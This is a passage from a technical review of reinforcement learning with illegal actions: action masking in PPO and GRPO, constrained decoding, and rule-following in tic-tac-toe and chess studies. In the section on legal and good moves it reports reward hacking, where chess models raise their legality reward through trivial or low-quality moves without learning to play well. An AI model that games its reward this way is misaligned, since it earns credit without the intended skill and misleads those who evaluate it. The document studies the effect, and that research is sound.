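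Huang and Ontañón prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the masked policy is still differentiable and the policy gradient theorem applies.

They also compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which a worker gathers resources and carries them to a base. The agents were small neural networks trained from scratch with PPO, not language models. An agent picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Most squares hold no unit that the agent controls, so a random pick is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4-by-4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24-by-24 map. The mask covered the choice of unit and of attack target, but not details such as the direction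 of a move.

The table shows the average return over four random seeds at the end of training. A return of 40 counts as solving the task. The last two columns are from experiments described later.

| Map | Penalty of 0.01 | Mask | Mask for sampling only | Trained with a mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 by 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
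| 24 by 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action, and 0.01 gave the best or joint best return on every map. A penalty of 1 was so harsh that agents earned no reward even on the smallest map. Agents with a mask found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time, while those without one needed up to 3.4%.

On the larger maps, the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid actions but not to play well. With a penalty of 0.01, they almost never picked an invalid unit by the end of training, but they gathered almost nothing. Without a penalty, agents on the 10-by-10 map made about 193 invalid picks in an episode of at most 200 steps. An agent can therefore have a violation rate near zero while doing almost nothing useful.

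The gap between masking illegal moves and penalizing them is probably smaller for language models. Even before fine-tuning, they are somewhat more likely to choose sensible actions, so they should reach a first reward sooner than a network that picks squares at random.

### Sampling with a mask and updating without it

A mask can destabilise training if the program applies it when the agent plays but forgets it when calculating the update. Suppose the model gives two legal moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and illegal moves share the remaining 0.2. The mask rescales the legal moves to 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent samples from those. If the update then uses the unmasked probabilities, the importance ratios before any training are

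$$\rho_1=\frac{0.6}{0.75}=0.8,\qquad \rho_2=\frac{0.2}{0.25}=0.8$$

Both ratios should be 1, because the policy has not changed. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, they already equal the lower clipping limit. A punished move therefore stops contributing to the gradient as soon as its probability falls. A rewarded move keeps contributing until its ratio reaches 1.2, so the first move's probability can rise from 0.6 to 0.9, an increase of 50% instead of the 20% that PPO's clipping is meant to allow.

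The starting ratio equals the total probability of the legal moves. If illegal moves have a total probability above 0.2, every ratio starts below the limit, so punished moves contribute nothing from the first step and the agent learns only from its successes.

The correct calculation applies the same mask to both policies. With $L$ as the set of legal moves,

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(i)\,/\sum_{j\in L}\pi_\theta(j)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(i)\,/\sum_{j\in L}\pi_{\text{old}}(j)}$$

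With the mask applied to both the old and new probabilities, both ratios equal 1 before training (0.75/0.75 and 0.25/0.25). If an update moves the model's own probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, the masked probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375, and the ratios are 0.83 and 1.5. The mismatched calculation, which divides the new unmasked probabilities by the old masked ones, would give 0.67 and 1.2. The program has to save the mask with each rollout so that it can apply the same mask when it computes the ratios.

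A KL penalty should also be computed with the same mask on the policy and the reference model. If the program masks only the policy, and legal moves have a total probability of 0.8 before masking, two identical models appear to differ by $\log(1/0.8)\approx0.22$. Training then penalises the policy for giving illegal moves zero probability.

Huang and Ontañón deliberately tested the mismatch, which they called "naive" masking. The agents still did well, as the table shows, and on the smallest map they even learned to cross to the other side for extra resources. But they took longer to solve the task on the two largest maps, needing 31% and 49% of the training time, compared with 11% and 18% for correctly masked agents.

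The measured divergence between successive policies was also far higher with naive masking, though part of that may be an artefact of comparing masked with unmasked probabilities. On the largest map, a new agent puts about 0.35% of its probability on valid units, so this comparison would give a divergence of about 5.7 before the first update.

The formulas also suggest why such agents can still learn. When only rewarded moves contribute, every update lowers the logits of the illegal moves. The legal moves' share of the probability then grows, the starting ratios approach 1, and the mismatch shrinks.

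### Scoring every legal move

A language model usually needs several tokens to write a move, so there is no single logit to mask. One solution is to let the model score the full text of each candidate action and then divide by the total:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in L}p(b\mid s)},\qquad p(a\mid s)=\prod_k p(w_k\mid s,w_{<k})$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and $w_k$ are the tokens of action $a$. The program samples an action from $P$, and PPO updates the model using the same $P$, which avoids the mismatch.

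In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Carta, Romac and colleagues used this method to train a 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 language model on a text version of BabyAI. The model completed 80% of its tasks after 250,000 steps and about 90% after 600,000. The same network without its language training failed, whether it scored the text of each command or had one output per command, so the language training seems to matter more than how the model chooses actions.

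The candidate actions were the same six commands in every state, such as "go forward" and "pick up". The parser can therefore read any action the agent chooses, but the state may not allow it. For example, the agent can choose "pick up" with nothing in front of it. To guarantee legality, the program has to supply a list of the moves that are legal in the current state every turn.

A valid command can still be a poor choice. When Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms after training, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the success rate fell by 87%, to 0.12, even though every choice was still a valid command.

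Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, found that scoring actions by multiplying their token probabilities favours short actions, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. For example, if each token has a probability of 0.5 in a two-token action and 0.6 in a four-token action, the actions score 0.25 and about 0.13. If these are the only two legal moves, the shorter one is chosen about 66% of the time, even though each token of the longer one is more likely.

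To correct this, they divide the log-probability by the number of words before normalising. The scores become 0.5 and 0.6, and the longer action gets about 55% of the probability. Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects, because the later pieces of a word are nearly certain once the first piece appears. In their kitchen game, the model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". If "ch" has a probability of 0.1 and "op" then has 0.95, averaging over tokens raises the word's score from about 0.10 to 0.31.

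Tan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two tasks in the kitchen game Overcooked and two in a simulated household, with three random seeds. Without a correction for action length, the agent learned quickly in three of the four tasks, but then its performance dropped suddenly and severely. With a correction based on word count, it learned the best policy in all four. The parser could read every action, so malformed outputs cannot have caused the drops, and a mask that prevents such outputs does not necessarily make training stable.

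The researchers also saw training become unstable when they updated the model several times on the same data, so they used each sample only once.

The main drawback is the extra computation. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, the model has to process 30 continuations to make one choice. Carta and colleagues spread the commands over several parallel copies of the model. Tan and colleagues had to use small batches, and they acknowledge that training an ordinary PPO agent from scratch is far faster and takes far less computation. Both studies score each action straight after the description of the situation, without written reasoning. An agent could write its reasoning freely and then score the legal moves, but training would have to treat the two parts of the output differently.

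### Blocking tokens as the model writes

Token blocking avoids scoring each move separately. At every step, the program works out which next tokens can still lead to an allowed output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi^G(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\mathbf 1[y_t\in V_t]}{\sum_{v\in V_t}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

$V_t$ is the set of tokens allowed at step $t$. Developers often define it with a grammar, a formal description of every valid output. A grammar for chess notation rules out malformed moves but not illegal ones. To exclude illegal moves, the program has to build $V_t$ from the current position.

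The rescaling accounts for only the next token, which distorts the choice between complete moves. Suppose the only legal moves in a chess position are e2e3, a pawn move, and g1f3, a knight move. The model writes the starting square as one token and the destination as another. It gives g1 a probability of 0.4 and e2 a probability of 0.6, mostly because it assigns a high probability to e2e4, which is illegal here because another piece occupies e4.

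| Move | Legal? | Model's own probability | Conditioned on a legal move | With token blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2e4 | No, e4 is occupied | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| e2e3 | Yes | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| g1f3 | Yes | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.4 |
| g1e2 | No, its own pawn is on e2 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The model assigns the knight move six times the probability of e2e3. Conditioning on the move being legal preserves that ratio. Token blocking removes the illegal continuation e4 only after the model has generated e2, so the model plays e2e3 60% of the time.

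Scoring both legal moves in full, as Carta and colleagues do, gives the exact conditioned probabilities. This is feasible in chess because a position rarely has more than a few dozen legal moves. When an output has too many valid forms to score, as a translation does, developers have to accept the distortion or correct it some other way.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning as the correction. The paper tests this on text tasks rather than games, including turning English sentences into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language. In one example, the untrained model's most likely first token was "THE", with a probability of 0.82. The grammar then allowed only glosses beginning with those letters, so the model had to finish "THEREFORE-DESC" with tokens to which it had given almost no probability.

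During training, the model generates several outputs for each input, using only what the grammar allows. A frozen copy of the model scores each output by how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be recovered from it. Training then raises the probability of the outputs that score above the others in their group. The gloss score (BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation) rose from 0.342 to 0.570 for the model with one billion parameters, from 0.628 to 0.686 for the one with three billion, and from 0.611 to 0.754 for the one with eight billion. Each configuration had only one training run.

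The grammar still allowed the model to find valid but useless outputs, so valid outputs alone did not show competence, as with the penalised μRTS agents. In a task that asked for the names in a sentence, the model could leave a field empty. When Tuccio and colleagues rewarded only the likelihood of the output, the one-billion-parameter model left 24% of the fields that needed a name empty, up from 9% before training.

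Tuccio and colleagues sample with the mask but update with unmasked probabilities, because rescaling the probabilities over the legal tokens would hide the difference between a token with high probability under the model and a token that is the only one the mask allows. Their update has no importance ratio or clipping, so it avoids the problem of ratios that start at 0.8.

In PPO or GRPO, the same choice would cause more problems for multi-token moves than for single-token ones. In the chess example, the destination in e2e3 has an unmasked probability of 0.1 and a masked probability of 1, so its ratio starts at 0.1. The ratio for the destination in g1f3 starts at 0.9. With the usual clipping, training could penalize the knight's destination but not the pawn's, although the model plays the pawn move more often under token blocking. Masking both probabilities makes every ratio start at 1.

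With correct masking, training can also reduce the distortion, because if e2e3 keeps losing, the update lowers the probability of its first token. The distortion therefore mainly affects which moves the agent tries early in training. GrammarRL is also harder to apply to games because it needs a new round of training for each new grammar. Each of its tasks had a fixed grammar, but in chess, where *Mixture of Masters* also uses constrained generation, the legal moves change every turn.

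### Listing the allowed moves in the prompt

Listing the legal moves in the prompt does not prevent the model from writing an illegal one, because every token is still available. Zheng, Sun and colleagues' agents still produced some invalid actions when given such a list.

In *VAM*, short for Verbalized Action Masking, such a list serves mainly to make a chess model try more moves. The prompt contains the position, all the legal moves and a second list of allowed moves. Training then works as follows:

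1. The model writes a group of eight outputs, each with one move.
2. The Stockfish engine scores the moves. An unreadable move, or a move outside the allowed list, receives a fixed penalty.
3. If no output contains the engine's best move, the program deletes the moves just tried from the allowed list and asks again, for up to four rounds.
4. GRPO treats each round as a separate group, with its own prompt.

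The model samples without a mask, so the importance ratios start at 1. The extra computation comes from a longer prompt and up to 32 outputs for one position.

From the second round on, the penalty also applies to legal chess moves that are no longer on the allowed list. Training therefore teaches the model to follow the list, which is a different skill from knowing which moves the rules permit.

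The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters. The main baseline was GRPO with the same engine scores but no deletion of moves. Another baseline trained each model to imitate its own correct answers. To collect these, the researchers sampled eight answers for each of 100,000 positions and kept those that matched the known solution, which were 5.7% of the smaller model's answers and 8.9% of the larger one's.

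| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 10,000 new positions, one move each, equal numbers of training rollouts | Better than GRPO at both sizes, and the smaller model beat the larger one trained with GRPO |
| Full games | 50 games against each of two settings of a weak Stockfish | Smaller average loss per move than GRPO at both sizes |

*VAM* reports accuracy and loss per move, which is how much each move worsens the position according to the engine's evaluation. Both are plotted as curves, which show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps between them.

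These experiments test the effect of shortening the list of legal moves. They do not show whether providing a list reduces illegal moves, because the GRPO prompt also included one. Only the Verbalized Action Masking prompt described the allowed moves as a shortlist of often promising candidates, which may also have influenced how the model reasoned.

The training data may explain part of the advantage in full games. Verbalized Action Masking used positions from play against an engine, while the listed settings for GRPO include no such opponent. When the researchers tested their own method with both kinds of data, positions from play led to better full games, while a fixed collection of positions led to better puzzle accuracy.

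Neither test measures rule violations separately. An illegal move in a puzzle counts as a wrong answer. In a full game, the model gets up to three attempts before it forfeits, and the loss per move covers only the moves it played. The researchers recorded how often the outputs were well formed and legal, but their main results do not include those rates.

### Playing without the mask

The main objection to masks is that a model trained with one never learns to avoid illegal moves, because it never plays them and so is never penalised for them. In the four-move example, the model's probability for the illegal move before masking rises from 0.100 to 0.105 after a masked update that punishes the first move, and falls to 0.084 after one that rewards it. Both changes are side effects of changes to the legal moves' scores.

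Huang and Ontañón tested this by removing the mask from trained μRTS agents. On the 4-by-4 map, the agents then made about 81 invalid picks per episode of at most 200 steps, and their return fell from 40 to 33.5. On the 16-by-16 map, they made about 166, and their return fell from 40 to 17.3. On the three larger maps, they still did far better than agents trained with a penalty, which broke fewer rules but gathered almost nothing. On the smallest map, the agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 did better.

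Zabounidis and colleagues found a much steeper drop in the survival game Craftax, again with agents that were not language models. Agents trained with a mask scored 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it.

As a remedy, they trained the network to predict which actions are valid, which they call feasibility classification. The network gets one extra output per action, trained on the true mask. When the true mask is no longer available, the program allows every action whose predicted probability of being valid exceeds 0.5.

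Most actions hardly matter at any moment, so the training gives more weight to errors that would change what the agent does. The program sets these weights by comparing the agent's action probabilities under the true mask with those under the predicted mask. The table gives returns in Craftax for the best-performing type of network, averaged over four seeds.

| Training | Tested with the true mask | Tested without it |
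|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier, all actions weighted equally | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and classifier, weighted by effect on the agent | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Zabounidis and colleagues report that doing without the true mask lowers performance by 2%, a figure that compares the classifier agent's 43.2 with the 43.9 of an agent that never had a mask. The classifier agent's own performance fell about 11% when it lost the true mask, from 48.8 to 43.2. Once the agent trained without a mask had recovered from valid action suppression, it did as well as the classifier agent did without the true mask.

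A predicted mask also doesn't guarantee legal moves. The classifier was right 99% of the time, but with 43 actions and independent errors, it would misjudge at least one action on about 35% of turns. The agent may then break a rule if an illegal action is allowed, or be unable to make progress if the only useful action is forbidden.

Removing the mask may harm language models less, because they have learned something about the rules before fine-tuning starts. In chess or Sokoban, developers can also avoid the problem by keeping the mask, since the game program can always list the legal moves. This problem matters more for agents that train in a simulation and then work where no program can supply the list.

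A mask also hides policy drift towards illegal moves, because the game log shows none however much probability the model gives them. Developers can check for this drift by recording the total probability of the legal moves before masking, which was 0.8 in the two-move example. If that total falls during training, the model is giving more probability to illegal moves.

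## Whether reinforcement learning teaches the rules

A more direct way to look for drift is to count the model's illegal moves without a mask before and after training. Three studies did this for tic-tac-toe or chess, and legal moves became more common in all three. However, how much the models learned about the rules varied a lot between the studies, and more legal moves often didn't mean better play.

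### From guessing to legal play in tic-tac-toe

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* used GRPO to train three small language models on single tic-tac-toe positions. The researchers trained on about 80% of the game's 5,478 reachable positions and kept 549 for testing. Training lasted 2,240 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The table gives the share of answers that were legal at each model's best checkpoint.

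| Model | Before training | After training | After training, board drawn as a grid of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.7% | 100.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 26.8% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |

The researchers forced the untrained models to fill in the required template, so bad formatting doesn't explain the low starting rates.

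Random guessing provides a baseline for judging the gains. Moves are numbered 1 to 9 for X and 10 to 18 for O, and an unfinished position has 3.6 free squares on average. A random pick from all 18 numbers would therefore be legal about 20% of the time, and a random pick from the correct player's nine about 40% of the time. Llama's 36.4% is no better than a model would score if it had learned only which numbers belong to which player. The comparison is rough because the test positions also include finished games, but it suggests that only the largest model fully learned to avoid occupied squares.

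That model also played complete games against opponents that included leading commercial models. An illegal or unreadable move lost the game at once. The untrained version forfeited 121 of its 160 games this way, and the trained version forfeited none of its 154. If the games were independent, the trained version's true forfeit rate is unlikely to be above about 2%. It still lost 84 games through legal play.

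The paper does not state whether the prompt listed the legal moves, but its usual description of the board names every empty square, so the model could read the legal moves from the text. When the researchers drew the board as a grid of characters instead, the largest model's legality fell from 100% to 65.6%. Replacing X and O with random symbols lowered it only to 96.5%. The model had learned to apply the rules to the usual description, and this skill only partly carried over to the grid.

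Training may have taught the model to use information it already had. A simple classifier could identify whose turn it was from the untrained model's internal activations without error, yet that model chose a legal move only 11.7% of the time.

### Fewer false checkmates in chess

*The Weight of Silence* trained Qwen3-14B to choose one move in a chess position. Its prompt did not list the legal moves, unlike the prompts in *VAM*. GRPO compared four outputs at a time. An unreadable answer, an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate earned −1. Any other legal move earned $e^{-c/120}$, where $c$ is how much worse the move is than the engine's best one, in hundredths of a pawn. A move half a pawn worse than the best one earns 0.66, and a move five pawns worse earns 0.02.

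The study ran this training from two starting points. In the first, the model wrote all its reasoning in words. In the second, part of the reasoning was latent, with the model feeding its internal state back to itself instead of writing words. Both versions had first learned by imitation from about 12,000 positions with written explanations. The table shows the results on the same 100 test positions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

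| Checkpoint | Legal moves | False checkmate claims | Legal share of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 38 | 28 | 53% |
| Written reasoning, after 500 steps | 52 | 0 | 52% |
| Latent reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 48 | 19 | 59% |
| Latent reasoning, after 150 steps | 61 | 0 | 61% |

The completions that the paper prints in full end with the checkmate claim and give no move. If the other false claims do the same, nearly all of the gain in legality comes from their disappearance, and the moves the model did offer were about as likely to be legal after training as before. A third run, which sampled the latent states at random, is consistent with this explanation. Its legal moves rose from 44 to 50 and its false claims fell from 26 to 15, so the legal share of its other answers was 59% at both points.

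The clearest change is that the model stopped giving answers that contain no move. Such answers are malformed outputs by the definitions used here, although the paper's format score was 100% throughout. The model may still have learned something about how the pieces move. It may have claimed checkmate in the hardest positions, where it now has to find moves.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. A second evaluation of the trained latent model found 58% legal moves, and a larger one on 1,000 positions found 56.7%, with five false checkmate claims. Each version had only one training run. The latent states seem to matter little, because replacing them with random ones left the trained model's legality at 60%.

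### How supervised training affects later legality

Both versions of that chess model learned by imitation before reinforcement learning, and the choice of imitation data can make a large difference. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) compared several kinds of chess data in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15 million tokens of each mix, then applied a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, using 8,000 examples. They tested each model on 400 positions without giving it a list of legal moves.

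They measured the quality of each legal move by ranking it among all the legal moves in its position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A player who chose legal moves at random would average 0.5. They also counted moves they class as trivial. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised data | Legal moves | Average rank | Trivial moves |
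|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model's good answers, one task | 34% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.52 | 4% → 55% |
| A larger model's good answers, four tasks | 37% → 73% | 0.63 → 0.60 | 5% → 48% |
| Engine search described in words | 40% → 67% | 0.61 → 0.53 | 3% → 46% |
| Questions about the board | 44% → 72% | 0.59 → 0.54 | 3% → 40% |
| A larger model's comments on given moves | 36% → 71% | 0.60 → 0.54 | 3% → 42% |
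| Best move only | 44% → 93% | 0.64 → 0.71 | 4% → 31% |
| Best line of four to six moves | 48% → 85% | 0.62 → 0.63 | 2% → 64% |
| Best move, plus most of the other data | 60% → 90% | 0.60 → 0.71 | 3% → 14% |

Before any of this training, the model chose a legal move in 8% of positions. Reinforcement learning added 27 to 49 percentage points in every row, far more than chance would produce in 400 positions.

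The starting rate was a poor guide to the final one. Two models began at 44%, but the one trained on questions about the board reached 72% and the one trained on best moves reached 93%. This is surprising because the questions directly tested the rules by asking whether a given move was legal, whether a king was in check and how many legal moves a piece had. The best-move data contained only a board and the engine's choice.

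Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that a model must absorb much of this knowledge about the board to predict strong moves. They also found that a small test model soon predicted many answers to the board questions with near certainty, so there may have been less left to learn from those questions. Both explanations fit the results, but the study does not isolate either one.

Reinforcement learning also made the written reasoning more accurate, although the reward did not depend on it. Across the runs, models whose reasoning mentioned more legal moves after the supervised stage tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. That score is an average over four tasks, so the correlation does not show that accurate reasoning causes more legal play. The model trained only on best moves made legal moves most often by the end of training, yet its reasoning often did not match the move it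 chose.

More stable training did not come with more legal moves either. In longer runs, Dionisopoulos and colleagues saw steadier reward curves after training on best lines than after training on best moves. In the shorter runs in the table, however, the best-line model ended with 85% legal moves, against 93% for the best-move model, and made twice as many trivial moves.

### Legal moves and good moves

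Trivial moves explain much of the rise in legality. Assuming all of them were legal, the share of answers that were both legal and non-trivial grew substantially only in the two rows with best-move data. In the other six rows, extra trivial moves account for most or all of the gain in legality. This holds whether the percentages refer to all answers or only to legal ones.

The first row shows this most clearly. That model practised only choosing a move, while most of the others divided the same number of examples among four tasks. Its legality rose by 48 points, but its average rank fell from 0.63 to 0.52, almost the level of a random legal player. It had learned to find legal moves without learning which were good. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call such behaviour reward hacking, which means earning reward without acquiring the intended skill.

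In *The Weight of Silence*, move quality changed little. The share of positions in which the model found the engine's top move stayed at 9% or 10%. With latent reasoning, the number of legal moves rose from 48 to 61, while best moves fell from 10 to 9. In the 42 positions where both versions of that model played a legal move, the median difference in quality was zero.

When a GRPO group contains illegal moves, a weak legal move can receive a positive advantage, which may explain why quality did not improve. Suppose two of four outputs are illegal and earn −1, a strong move earns 0.9 and a weak one earns 0.1. The advantages are −0.94 for each illegal move, 1.43 for the strong move and 0.44 for the weak one. The advantages reflect quality alone only if all four moves are legal, and such groups are probably uncommon while about half the answers break the rules.

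The study presents its reward as a way to keep legality from competing with quality, since an illegal move gets no quality score. The advantages above show that the two still compete within a group. Even so, the design did better than an earlier version that summed separate rewards for legality and quality. Under that version, the model learned to collect the legality reward, and its moves became worse than they were after imitation learning.

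Hwang and colleagues (2025) also found a limit on quality when they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on chess puzzles, with a reward based on the estimated chance of winning after each move. According to *The Weight of Silence*, move quality levelled off well below expert strength, and Hwang and colleagues attributed this to gaps in what the models knew about chess before reinforcement learning. They evaluated accuracy, so their result provides little evidence about illegal moves.

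Learning the rules first can still help a model learn to play well. In the tic-tac-toe study, the researchers trained each model to choose the best move, starting either from the original model or from a checkpoint that had already practised legal moves. Starting from the checkpoint raised accuracy for all three models, from 71.6% to 75.6% for the largest, from 34.6% to 42.1% for the smaller Qwen model, and from 10.4% to 27.3% for Llama. It also meant more training in total, so part of the difference may come from the extra practice.

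#### What a violation costs over a whole game

A legal-move rate that looks high for single positions can be far too low for a complete game. If errors were independent, a model that plays legally 61% of the time would get through ten moves without a violation less than 1% of the time. At 93%, it would complete a 40-move game about once in 18 attempts. Neither the chess model in *The Weight of Silence* nor the best one in the table above could reliably finish a game without retries or a mask.

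The chess models in *Mixture of Masters* come much closer to playing only legal moves. They have 50 million parameters, and each learned from game records, first from a large public collection and then from one grandmaster's games. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, they completed 78% to 87% of their games without an illegal move. If a model made 50 moves per game, about 99.5% to 99.7% of its moves were legal. Imitation alone can therefore teach a model the rules of chess very well if it sees enough games.

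The study also tests reinforcement learning with the legality reward described earlier, but excludes that phase from its main results so that the reward cannot affect the comparison of playing styles. The reward is the same for every legal move, so it cannot teach a model to choose between them.

When constrained generation blocked illegal moves, the five strongest models' average score against Stockfish rose from 64.1% to 77.1%, counting a draw as half a win. The gains ranged from 11 to 15 points. If the models had been forfeiting about 15% of their games, they were already scoring about 75% in the rest, so most of the gain probably came from finishing games they would otherwise have forfeited. Training for legality could raise scores by at most a similar amount, unless it also improved the moves.

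### Why training taught the rules here and not elsewhere

These results seem to contradict the collapses in ARLArena, where two loosely clipped runs stopped following the required format near step 130 even though the model had first learned by imitation. Several differences between the studies could explain the apparent conflict, but the evidence for each is uneven.

#### The learning rate

The learning rate is the explanation with the most direct support. *The Weight of Silence* tested two rates on the latent model, using the same starting checkpoint and reward. At $5\times10^{-6}$, legality collapsed at the same steps where the policy began to move away from the reference model. At $2\times10^{-6}$, legality rose to 61%. This comparison rests on one run at each rate. The higher rate did not cause a similar collapse in the model that reasoned in words, so a rate that is safe for one starting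 point may be unsafe for another.

#### One move or many turns

All three before-and-after studies trained the model on single positions. In this setup, a violation affects only the output that contains it, and the reward applies to that move alone. In a long game, an illegal move can receive credit for a later win and stays in the transcript that the model reads next. These differences could make one-move training much safer, but no study tested this by training the same model both ways and comparing its illegal moves.

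The tic-tac-toe result shows that legal play learned from single positions can carry over to complete games. This may not hold for chess, because the tic-tac-toe training set covered most of the positions a game can reach. Training over many turns does not always lead to violations. Zheng, Sun and colleagues' ALFWorld agents, whose prompts listed the available actions, hardly ever chose an invalid one by the end of training.

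#### A reward for legality

The tic-tac-toe study gave a separate reward for legal moves, and *The Weight of Silence* scored an illegal move below every legal one. Such a reward plausibly speeds up learning, but the board-game studies did not test this, because none removed the legality reward while keeping everything else the same.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that a penalty for breaking rules is neither sufficient nor always necessary to teach them. ARLArena penalised malformed outputs, but in some runs the model still stopped following the required format. In Dupty and colleagues' household tasks, violations declined even without the penalty for repeated observations, and declined faster with it. These experiments partly test the role of a direct reward, but only outside board games.

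#### Length of training

A run can also end before a collapse would appear. ARLArena's two failed runs collapsed after step 100, so they would have seemed stable if they had stopped there. The latent chess model trained for 150 steps, and its legality was still rising slightly at the end. This explanation is also a conjecture, because step counts are hard to compare between studies that make different numbers of updates on each batch.

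The tic-tac-toe models trained for far longer, which counts against the idea that legality rises only in short runs. But the published legality rates come from each model's best checkpoint, so they would not show a later decline. The final checkpoint's rate would be better evidence of whether training is stable.

#### The starting model

Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that the starting model had a large effect on later legality, with final rates from 67% to 93%. They did not test whether the starting model determines if legality collapses, because legality rose in every run in the table.

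None of the models in the three before-and-after comparisons began above 60% legality, and some began close to random guessing. A penalty can greatly improve a model that breaks the rules half the time, but a model that almost never breaks them has little room to improve and could get much worse. These studies are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce frequent violations, but weak evidence that it preserves nearly perfect rule-following.

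Further training can lower legality even without reinforcement learning. In *The Weight of Silence*, the model learned latent reasoning by imitation alone, replacing one more section of written reasoning at each stage. Legality was 46% after the first stage, 48% after the second and 19% after the third, before any reward was used.

A stronger test would be to take a model that rarely breaks the rules, such as one of the small grandmaster models, train it only on the results of complete games, and count its illegal moves at every checkpoint. This would show whether the model loses its ability to follow the rules when the reward no longer scores legality directly.
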